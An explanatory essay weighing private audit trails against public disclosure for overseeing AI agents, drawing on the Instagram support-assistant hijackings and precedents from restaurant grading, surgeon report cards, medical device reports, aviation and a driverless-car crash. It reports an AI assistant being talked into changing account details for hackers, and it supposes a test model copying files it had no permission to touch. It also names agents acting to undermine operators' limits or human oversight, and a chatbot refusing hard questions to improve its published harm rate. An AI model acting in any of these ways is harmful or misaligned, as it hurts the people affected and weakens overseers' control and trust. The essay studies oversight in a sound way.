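# Private audit trails versus public disclosure in AI oversight

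## What are private audit trails and public disclosure?

Private audit trails and public disclosure are two ways of overseeing artificial intelligence. A private audit trail is a record of what an AI system or its developer did, which the holder keeps privately for an authorised investigator to examine later. Public disclosure gives information to people outside the developer and the regulator, either through notice to the particular people or organisations affected by an AI system's action or decision, or through publication to everyone.

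The choice between private audit trails and public disclosure has become more pressing as companies hand work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can edit files, submit forms or change bookings through other software without a person approving each step. The developer builds the model inside the agent, and the deployer uses that model in a product or organisation, though sometimes one company does both. If a bank buys a language model to answer mortgage questions, the bank is the deployer and the firm that sold the model is the developer, and each holds records that the other lacks.

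### One changed account

In March 2026, Meta, the owner of Instagram, announced an AI support assistant for people with account problems. Hackers then gained access to other people's accounts by asking the assistant for it, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media. The abuse went on for months.

A good log of one such episode would record the hacker's typed request, the call the assistant made to the software that changes account details, the permission under which it made that call, the old and new details, and the time of each step. With a few thousand such entries, an investigator could date the first misuse, list the affected accounts and find the check that failed.

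The account holder had much less information. One user posted that her password seemed to have changed without her knowledge, and she could not tell whether the cause was a glitch or an attack. Meta began writing to thousands of people in early June. By then the press had reported the flaw, but not how many people it had affected. The notification letter gave the number of victims for the first time, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put it at more than 20,000.

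If Meta kept a full log through those months, the log alone did not stop the hackers, because somebody had to read it. The letters could reach the right people only because Meta could work out whose accounts the hackers had taken, which presumably required some kind of records.

### Who receives the information

Many arrangements fall between keeping audit logs entirely private and disclosing them to the public. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat disclosure as a set of choices about which information goes to which audience. They also describe phased schemes, in which a company first discloses fairly harmless information, such as error rates, and must disclose more detail if the figures are poor. In AI oversight, the main recipients are an investigator inside the company, a regulator, the affected party, and the public.

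An internal investigator can see the most and can fix the fault and reverse whatever is still reversible the fastest, but only with usable records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that its underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings it ran under, and who approved them. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads in many real deployments. Even with good records, the investigator still works for the organisation under investigation.

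A regulator can compare companies with one another, demand more documents and impose penalties. But what it learns often stays private, because it usually receives confidential reports that it may not freely release. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. Similarly, outside auditors sign non-disclosure agreements, and courts issue protective orders limiting who may read the evidence. Cofone and Strandburg accept such intermediaries as useful but warn that they bring their own conflicts of interest, so it matters, for instance, who pays the auditor.

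The affected party needs far less information than either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that it may be enough to tell such a person what action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. They can then secure an account, dispute a charge or start a lawsuit. The person may never have used the agent, as when a colleague's booking agent cancels their flight.

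Affected people also know things that no log contains. According to unnamed sources in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, large US banks have found outside AI agents at work inside customers' accounts, usually because the customer handed over a password, and many of the banks cannot tell whether the customer directed a given action. A record of a valid login and a completed transfer looks much the same either way, but the customer can usually say whether she asked for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Some of those people may have been engineers rather than customers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much notifying affected people would add, but it suggests that monitoring misses a good deal.

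"Everyone" includes journalists, researchers, voters and rival firms. They can notice that the same fault has appeared at five companies, switch providers, or press for a law. There is some evidence that public disclosure changes companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two precedents: injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made those differences public.

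Public disclosure also reaches people who want to cheat the system and competitors who want to copy it, and most readers can do little with a page of redacted code. Cofone and Strandburg still call disclosure to the public the gold standard, but would add expert audiences where the raw material is too technical or too sensitive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly assigns system documentation to regulators and auditors, the reasons for a single decision to the person it concerns, and aggregate results to the public.

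### Why a log is only evidence

None of these recipients can hold a company to account just by having a file. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Bovens, provides the standard analysis of why. It covers the institutions of the European Union, but the analysis applies to companies with little adjustment.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an inspector or even a single journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. These consequences need not be fines. Bovens includes a ruined reputation and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but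 still obtain redress for people.

Even a perfect log from the Instagram case would only supply material for an explanation. There is no accountability until some body can demand that explanation, ask why an assistant had the power to change account details on request, and act on a poor answer. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an agent's log may be evidence within an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described some trace of what the agent did, while just one clearly described how a person could contest an action. That gap is wide, although a single researcher did most of the classifying and deployed systems may have complaint routes that their documentation leaves out.

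Publication alone does not meet Bovens's test either. He argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A developer that describes its own mishap in a blog post, choosing the timing and wording, has met no obligation and answered no questions. But publication can help supply the consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) applies this way of thinking to AI. It discusses "audit advocacy", in which auditors take their results to an audience that can press for change, and treats this as the stage at which sanctions enter.

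Outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, so they do not know whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. AI products make it worse because a failure may start with the developer's training data, the deployer's instructions or a third firm's software. Ojewale and colleagues want these companies' records to share identifiers so that an investigator can follow one failure across all of them.

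### Four kinds of record

Four kinds of record can be kept in private audit trails or disclosed publicly, and they differ in what they contain and whom their release would hurt.

An *agent action log* is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls (instructions from the model to other software), permissions and effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on developers to build this logging and an interface that lets users inspect what the agent did for them. It also calls on deployers to make the log tamper-evident, so that an inspector can detect any later change.

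A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. If a model changed an account, its chain of thought might include its stated reasons for believing that the request came from the owner, which a list of actions would not show. The Singapore document calls for logs to include reasoning traces, including rejected plans. It is difficult to determine how far such text reflects the actual causes of the model's behavior.

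*Model provenance* covers where a model came from: its training data, the models it was built on or trained from, and its version history. A flaw in a base model can pass into every product that deployers build on it, so provenance matters to many people who have never heard of the model. Developers often publish part of this history in model cards, short documents that describe a model at release. Ojewale and colleagues object that an investigator also needs to know what changed between releases and who approved the changes.

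An *incident report* differs from the other three because someone writes it after the event, knowing who will read it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts alleged harms and near harms as incidents, whereas the EU's "serious incident" category mainly covers harm that has already happened. The EU category therefore leaves out most near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. It may also leave out control incidents that do no damage. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight.

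### The case for private trails

Defenders of logging first argue that logs are more complete. Nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and a continuous record keeps routine entries that a public summary would leave out. In the mortgage case, the decisive fact might be a settings change that a press office wouldn't think to mention.

This level of detail is tolerable because the logs are kept private. A full log may contain customers' personal information, the deployer's commercial methods and enough detail about a security hole to exploit it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes that incident reports include redacted logs, and that companies be ready to give investigators more complete ones. Cofone and Strandburg distrust most claims of secrecy, but they agree that disclosure to overseers alone is appropriate where public release would meaningfully help people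 game a system or would undermine innovation. They put the burden of showing this largely on the company.

The other half of the argument is that people write more candidly when the reader will not sue them or copy them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. It gives European aviation as a counterexample, where the law combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. A legal promise that nobody will use a candid report against the reporter, within stated limits, is called a safe harbour. The aviation example shows that such protection can exist, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies would respond to it as pilots and mechanics do, because a company has a share price to protect as well as a reputation.

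### The case for disclosure

The argument for public disclosure is that a private trail helps only if its holder searches it or a regulator knows enough to ask for it. Disclosure lets other people act without depending on either, as when an account holder receives a letter and can respond whether or not any official takes an interest.

Holders of private audit trails can miss incidents when they search their own records. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scanned for incidents in 2026, its first scan missed one of four, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). *Deviant Machines* also describes a dataset that the research organisation Transluce built from public material outside the developer's control. This dataset moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. Even an honest and competent company could make the same kind of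 mistake, and outsiders with their own sources can catch it.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators should not accept companies' reasons for secrecy at face value. They treat developers and deployers as agents of the public in the economist's sense, people who act on another's behalf while having interests of their own. A company with a biased or shoddy system benefits from secrecy just as a company with a real trade secret does, and both will give the same reasons for it.

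It is hard to measure how much companies voluntarily disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. Securities filings exist to inform investors, so a company that left an incident out may still have told a regulator or the people it harmed. The sample also tends to overstate disclosure, because it comes from public databases and so excludes incidents that nobody outside the company heard about.

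## Which harms can each approach catch?

In this section, a harm counts as caught only if someone who can stop or repair it learns of it and does so. Private audit trails and public disclosure each depend on a series of steps, and either approach misses the harm if any one of its steps fails.

### The two chains

A log helps only if it records the event, someone examines the relevant part and understands it, and someone then acts.

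Logging the event is mostly an engineering problem. It becomes harder when agents from several companies work on one task, because each company may log only its own part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for keeping such a trail coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Examining the log is usually the weaker step, since agents write entries far faster than people can read them. The same document recommends automated alerts on log data. Alerts help when harmful entries look unusual, but much less when they look routine, as an unwanted bank transfer can.

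Disclosure helps only if it reaches the affected people and they notice it, understand it and can act on it. Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007) analysed eighteen policies of "targeted transparency", a term that covers nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. It found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers.

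*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains that people use new information if they value it, if it reaches them when and where they make a decision, and if they can understand it. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little effect partly because workers could not easily change jobs or conditions. US states' rules on disclosing medical errors ran into trouble at an earlier step, because patients, nurses and even doctors may not know that an error has happened. Public registers of AI systems can fail at the last step, when people try to act on what they learn. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study which found that Canada's federal register lets people look up a system but gives them no way to challenge it.

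Fung and colleagues also consider what happens after people respond to a disclosure. The organisation that made it has to notice the response and then change what it does. An account holder who resets her password after a warning letter has protected herself, but the faulty assistant is still running. Whether the company repairs it depends on whether the managers who could order the repair learn of complaints or lost customers and think the repair is worth the cost.

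### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that this chain breaks so often that regulators should stop relying on it. They examine rules that make a business or professional give people standard information, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation, before they make a decision. They survey studies from many fields and conclude that such rules generally fail. They argue that success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must assemble and present it properly, and readers must find the time and skill to use it.

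Better drafting would not solve what they call the accumulation problem, which is that a person might read one disclosure carefully, but nobody can read all of them. In *TMI?*, a review of the two scholars' later book, Bubb (2015) repeats their count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical US mortgage closing.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can do damage by taking attention away from more useful information and by helping educated and well-off people most. It can weaken other legal protections too, because a court that might have struck out an oppressive hidden term may let the term stand once the company has formally disclosed it. An AI company could benefit in the same way from a line in its terms warning that an agent may make mistakes. Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed,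 and can do more harm than good".

Critics accept many of the examples but reject the general conclusion. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls the claim that disclosure almost never works far too broad. He points to "dynamic" disclosures, which aim to encourage sellers to improve their products. Testing whether buyers understood the label could miss this main effect. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts objects that the book mixes government-mandated disclosure with the fine print that companies' lawyers write to protect the companies, such as the iTunes terms.

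Disclosure may also change a company's behaviour even when readers ignore it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. They cite an assessment which found that the US rule on workplace chemicals seems to influence employers more than employees, especially where a union can interpret the information. So the labels that Fung and colleagues found of little use to individual workers may still have done some good. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies overestimate how closely the public is watching, and ask whether the effect will last once companies learn otherwise.

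Bubb proposes testing which disclosures work, without a presumption either way. He also points out that the critique mainly applies to information meant for careful deliberation. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet instead works by provoking a quick reaction.

Much of the critique applies only loosely to a notice about an AI incident. A letter telling someone that an agent changed her account email concerns one event that has already happened, and it may ask her to do only one thing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information, such as restaurant hygiene grades, can help. The accumulation problem still applies, and agents could make it worse. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and each one produces a message, its user will soon stop opening them. That is a good reason to reserve notices for actions with serious consequences.

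### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI agent wrongly changes some customers' accounts. The figures below are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so multiplying them gives the chance that every step succeeds.

- Log alone: 0.9 (recorded) × 0.05 (examined) × 0.8 (understood) = 0.036, or 3.6%.
- Notice alone: 0.7 (told) × 0.4 (noticed) × 0.5 (understood) × 0.5 (able to act) = 0.07, or 7%.

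Perfect recording would raise the share of cases the log catches only from 3.6% to 4%, while examining half of all cases, instead of 5%, would raise it to 36%. The notice has no step as weak as the log's 5% examination rate, but its four mediocre steps together still lose 93% of cases.

Whether the log or the notice catches more depends on the examination rate. The log would match the notice if somebody examined just under 10% of cases, which good automated alerts might achieve. The calculation also overstates what the log catches, because it assumes that an investigator who understands a problem always gets it fixed. If that happened half the time, the log would catch only 1.8%.

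Now suppose a customer complains, and the complaint raises the chance of examination from 0.05 to 0.6. The log's figure becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%.

That 43% applies only when somebody complains. If the only customers who complain are the 7% for whom the notice worked, the log catches 43% of their cases and 3.6% of the rest, or about 6.4% of all cases. At least one of the two approaches catches 10.3% of all cases, the same share as if complaints had no effect on investigators, because the customers who complained had already protected themselves. They do gain evidence for a refund or a lawsuit.

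The combined total rises when people complain about problems they can't fix alone. In the example, 14% of customers understand the notice, and half of them can't fix the problem alone. If that half complains, the log catches 43% of their cases too, and the combined total rises from 10.3% to about 13.1%.

The gain is larger when one fault affects many people. Suppose it affects twenty customers, and each case succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one notice works is then 77%, the chance that at least one examination of the log succeeds is 52%, and the chance that either happens is 89%. After the first discovery, an investigator can search the log for the same sequence of actions and find the other nineteen customers, including those who never opened their letters. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the company sent all twenty the same confusing letter, or if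 its log omitted the same crucial field every time, the cases would fail together and the extra customers would add little to the chance of discovery.

Political scientists have studied oversight that relies on complaints since *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasted "police patrols" with "fire alarms". In a patrol, the US Congress actively looks for misconduct by government agencies. With fire alarms, it relies on constituents and interest groups to report it. Bawn summarises the argument in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, writing that the prospect of an alarm is enough to deter some misconduct. She also sees problems with relying on alarms, which by definition come from groups that the agency's decisions affect. These groups may exaggerate or be mistaken. An AI company that received thousands of weak complaints could not keep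 examining 60% of them. Alarms also miss harms that nobody has felt.

### Five types of harm

In the worked example, the company can identify the victim, who can sometimes do something about the harm. Notice backed by a log suits this first type of harm best. Shi and DiFranzo propose tying every audience's view of an agent's action to the same identifier and source record. A customer's letter could then carry a reference number that leads an investigator to the right entry, which is one practical way a complaint could make examination more likely. Notice alone does little for people who have no means of correction, such as a job applicant with no right of appeal.

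Other harms are visible only across many cases, and bias is the main example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hiring model wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men. A rejected woman cannot tell whether she is one of the errors. Among 20 qualified applicants of each sex, the model would be expected to wrongly reject two or three women and one man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 10,000 of each, it would be expected to wrongly reject about 1,200 women and 600 men, a difference too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

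Finding such a pattern requires adding up the results of many decisions, so individual notices and log entries read one at a time are poor ways to detect it. Amazon did this internally when it tested a CV-screening system and found that it disadvantaged women, but outsiders can't count on a company to run such a test or report the results. The phased disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg favour would therefore start with a system's "error profile", the distribution of its error rates across groups. They argue that companies can disclose these figures without helping applicants to cheat or giving away trade secrets. A company with a large disparity would have to disclose more unless it could justify the disparity.

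US mortgage law works on a similar principle. Banks must publish their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood, and Fung and colleagues describe how advocacy groups and regulators used the data to challenge particular banks. Publication suits this type of harm because such groups have the time and skill to analyse figures that an individual borrower would ignore. Publication alone does not compensate anyone, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that New York City's rules on bias audits left remedies to other mechanisms.

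A third type is hazards that are dangerous to describe. If a particular series of requests makes a model help with a weapon, publishing the requests gives the method to anyone who wants it. Even accurate information released to protect people can lead to violence. Fung and colleagues report that some people used the published addresses of convicted sex offenders to carry out vigilante attacks. The details of such a hazard belong in a private trail or a confidential report, at least until the developer has fixed it.

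A company can warn customers about an attack and tell them to check their account details without explaining how the attackers got in. The case for secrecy also weakens once attackers know the method, as they did for months in the Instagram case. Cofone and Strandburg go further and argue that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh its harms even when worries about gaming are justified. But they have in mind people such as loan applicants who exploit a scoring system, and a mistaken disclosure there does far less harm than releasing instructions for a weapon.

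A fourth type of harm is a failure inside the developer that has no outside victim. During a test, a model might copy files it had no permission to touch, and staff might stop it before anyone outside is affected. There is nobody to notify and no customer to complain, so the chance that the log is examined would stay at 3.6% in the worked example. Unless an employee raises the alarm, somebody has to patrol, either because the developer pays people to review its logs or because a regulator requires it to. A confidential report then lets the regulator compare developers. Publication can still be worthwhile, because other developers may have the same fault without knowing it.

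The fifth type of harm is wrongdoing by the company that keeps the log. The wrongdoer then decides what to record, who may examine it and whether anyone acts on it. Even a tamper-evident log can't expose an event that the company never logged.

Disclosure written by the company has much the same weakness. Fung and colleagues recount that Enron and WorldCom, which were legally required to publish their earnings every quarter, both manipulated the figures, partly by keeping substantial expenses off the balance sheet. Catching a dishonest record-holder requires information it does not control, such as customers' own accounts of what happened or records that an independent body copied before any dispute began. Notices can help a little, because the company cannot delete a letter that a customer has kept.

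## What happened when other industries tried each approach?

The worked example used invented probabilities, but other industries have decades of experience with both private and published safety records. In a few cases, a regulator changed who could see the information but little else, so researchers could measure the effect of that change.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before 1998 without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant a card after its inspection, graded A for 90 points or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to put the card in the window. Inspections continued much as before, so the main change was that the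 public could see a record the regulator already held.

Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, after allowing for two changes in the scoring rules.

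Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full statistical model, they estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by about 20%.

Policymakers often cited that figure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions went on to adopt restaurant grades. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used many more years of data and found a different explanation. Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began, and then fell for years. The reported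 salmonella rate in Los Angeles dropped from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, it dropped from 24.8 to 11.0.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model still showed an effect of about the same size. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

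In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to California as a whole. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the improvement should then have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants. In the model, however, the drop in the first quarter of 1998 was equally large across the region. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, especially as the decline began years before any restaurant had a grade card.

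Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so there is still good evidence that customers and restaurants responded to publication. But without the hospital result, it is hard to rule out that generous grading explains part of the rise in scores. In other research, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

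A published safety grade for AI products could likewise attract customers and raise scores without reducing harm. To test whether grades reduce harm, a regulator would need a measure of harm that neither the developers nor the graders control, with several years of data from before the grades began. Incident counts may be as volatile as salmonella cases, since a single fault in a popular model could account for most of a year's incidents.

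### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and later for each surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could learn things from examining a patient that the data didn't include. They could therefore improve their published scores by turning away patients who were sicker than their records showed. In one survey from the period, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

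Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this had harmed patients. Earlier studies had mostly looked at people who received the operation, so they missed anyone a surgeon turned away. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, because surgeons had little influence over who had a heart attack. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

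Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The number of bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Sicker heart attack patients had more repeat heart attacks, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points. That rate averaged 9.4% for all heart attack patients in 1994.

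Meanwhile, the death rate among people who had bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. A hypothetical example shows how a hospital's published death rate can fall while more patients die. Suppose a hospital sees 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% will die after surgery, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% will die with surgery and 20% without it. If it operates on everyone, it should expect 3.6 deaths, for a published rate of 3.6%. If it turns the sicker patients away, its published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6.

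Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years, and that poor surgeons might eventually improve or leave the field. They also found that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treated them better. They suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness rather than only those who have an operation, which would make it harder to improve a score by selecting patients.

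That advice applies fairly directly to AI. If a company had to publish how often its medical chatbot gave harmful answers, it could lower the rate by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions, and some people might come to more harm without an answer. Measuring harm among everyone who asked, including those the chatbot refused, would reveal some of this. The study is less relevant to notices to affected parties, because a letter about one changed account doesn't rank the company against its rivals.

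### The device reports that doctors could not see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from medical device makers. It normally publishes them in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. But under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it allowed some manufacturers to send quarterly summaries to an internal database instead. The FDA said this let its staff review well-known risks more efficiently.

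In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. The devices involved included surgical staplers, which can cause serious bleeding if they fail to seal tissue. MAUDE held only 84 reports of harm from staplers, while the FDA acknowledged receiving nearly 10,000 through the summary programme, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. An FDA advisory panel later recommended stricter safety requirements for staplers. The agency ended the programme that June and released more than six million reports dating back to 1999, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

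The manufacturers had sent these reports to the regulator, as their exemptions required, but the surgeons who needed them to choose a stapler and prepare for a misfire did not have them. After Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon in Florida, witnessed a malfunction, he surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced one or knew a colleague who had. But each of them knew of only a few cases, and anyone who checked MAUDE would have found 84 reports and might reasonably have concluded that the problem was rare.

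A partly public database is riskier in one respect than an entirely private one, because readers can mistake it for the full record. The FDA tried to reduce this risk. It said in 2019 that, from 2017, it had required manufacturers still using the programme to file a public "companion" report each quarter with the total number of events. Readers still had to notice that a single entry might represent many malfunctions.

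Nobody can tell from these numbers how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented, because the reports vary in quality and a raw count means little without the number of operations. For AI, the case supports a modest rule that a public incident database should state prominently which classes of reports it leaves out and how many reports that is.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation has a confidential system designed to spread information. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company about their mistake, but there was no mechanism for passing the warning to other airlines, according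 to NASA (2021), so United's record of the near miss stayed private and TWA's crew never heard about it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily send it accounts of anything they consider unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, and NASA has no power to punish a pilot. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, analyse the reports and publish many of them in a searchable database that other crews can read.

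The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime, according to the regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*. The FAA also waives the penalty for some violations it discovers by other means. A pilot generally qualifies if they reported the violation to NASA within ten days, but only if it was unintentional.

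The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025). That is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain. The number of crashes the system has prevented is much harder to estimate, because it covers the whole country and aviation has changed in many other ways since 1976. The reports are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports, since reporting is voluntary.

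The system would be harder to copy for AI for two reasons. Like the European scheme described earlier, it protects individuals rather than companies, so the closest equivalent would be a reporting channel for engineers and operators. Removing names also works better in a large industry. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed account of an incident could identify the company even without its name.

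### Cockpit voice recorders

Cockpit voice recorders are closer to an AI system's log, because they run whether or not anyone reports a problem. After a serious US crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes the recorder and listens to it. Federal law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. Courts can obtain more if a party could not otherwise have a fair trial, and must seal any of it they admit as evidence, according to the statute on govinfo.

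Congress banned the release of cockpit audio after the crash of Delta Flight 1141 in 1988. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* recounts that the crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off, and that the release of the tape embarrassed the pilots and the airline. The law gives investigators the full recording but the public only a selection of its contents, so that private conversation stays private without hiding what caused a crash. No controlled comparison shows that pilots speak more freely because of the law.

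Cockpit recorders have two advantages that a company's AI logs usually lack. A crash is impossible to overlook, so investigators examine the recording nearly every time, though recordings of uneventful flights are almost never examined. An independent body also takes custody of the recording, so the airline cannot decide what investigators hear. The success of cockpit recorders therefore suggests that logs can help with obvious AI failures, but it is little evidence about failures that nobody notices.

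In 2026 the NTSB discovered that people had used image recognition and other computing methods to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies in its public case files. One of the recordings came from the UPS cargo plane that crashed in Louisville in 2025. The NTSB took its online files down while it looked for a solution, according to its *Docket Status*. Anyone who publishes a redacted AI log faces the same risk, since later tools may recover the redacted information.

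### Crash reports from driverless cars

Automated vehicles are the closest of these cases to AI agents, and their oversight combines private logs, mandatory reports to a regulator and partial publication. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Companies may have to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, or the crash involved a pedestrian, as Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains.

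The most serious test of the order came on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car's cameras and sensors recorded all of this, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. But the company's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

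In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because the company could no longer run its driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

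The log in this case was excellent, and the duty to report was clear. The process failed when people at the company turned the log into a written account. Publishing that account would not have helped, because the public would have read the same incomplete version. Officials uncovered the omission by comparing notes and obtaining the video, which is a strong argument for giving regulators access to original records as well as summaries. They also had advantages an AI regulator may lack, because the crash happened on a city street and emergency workers had to free an injured person.

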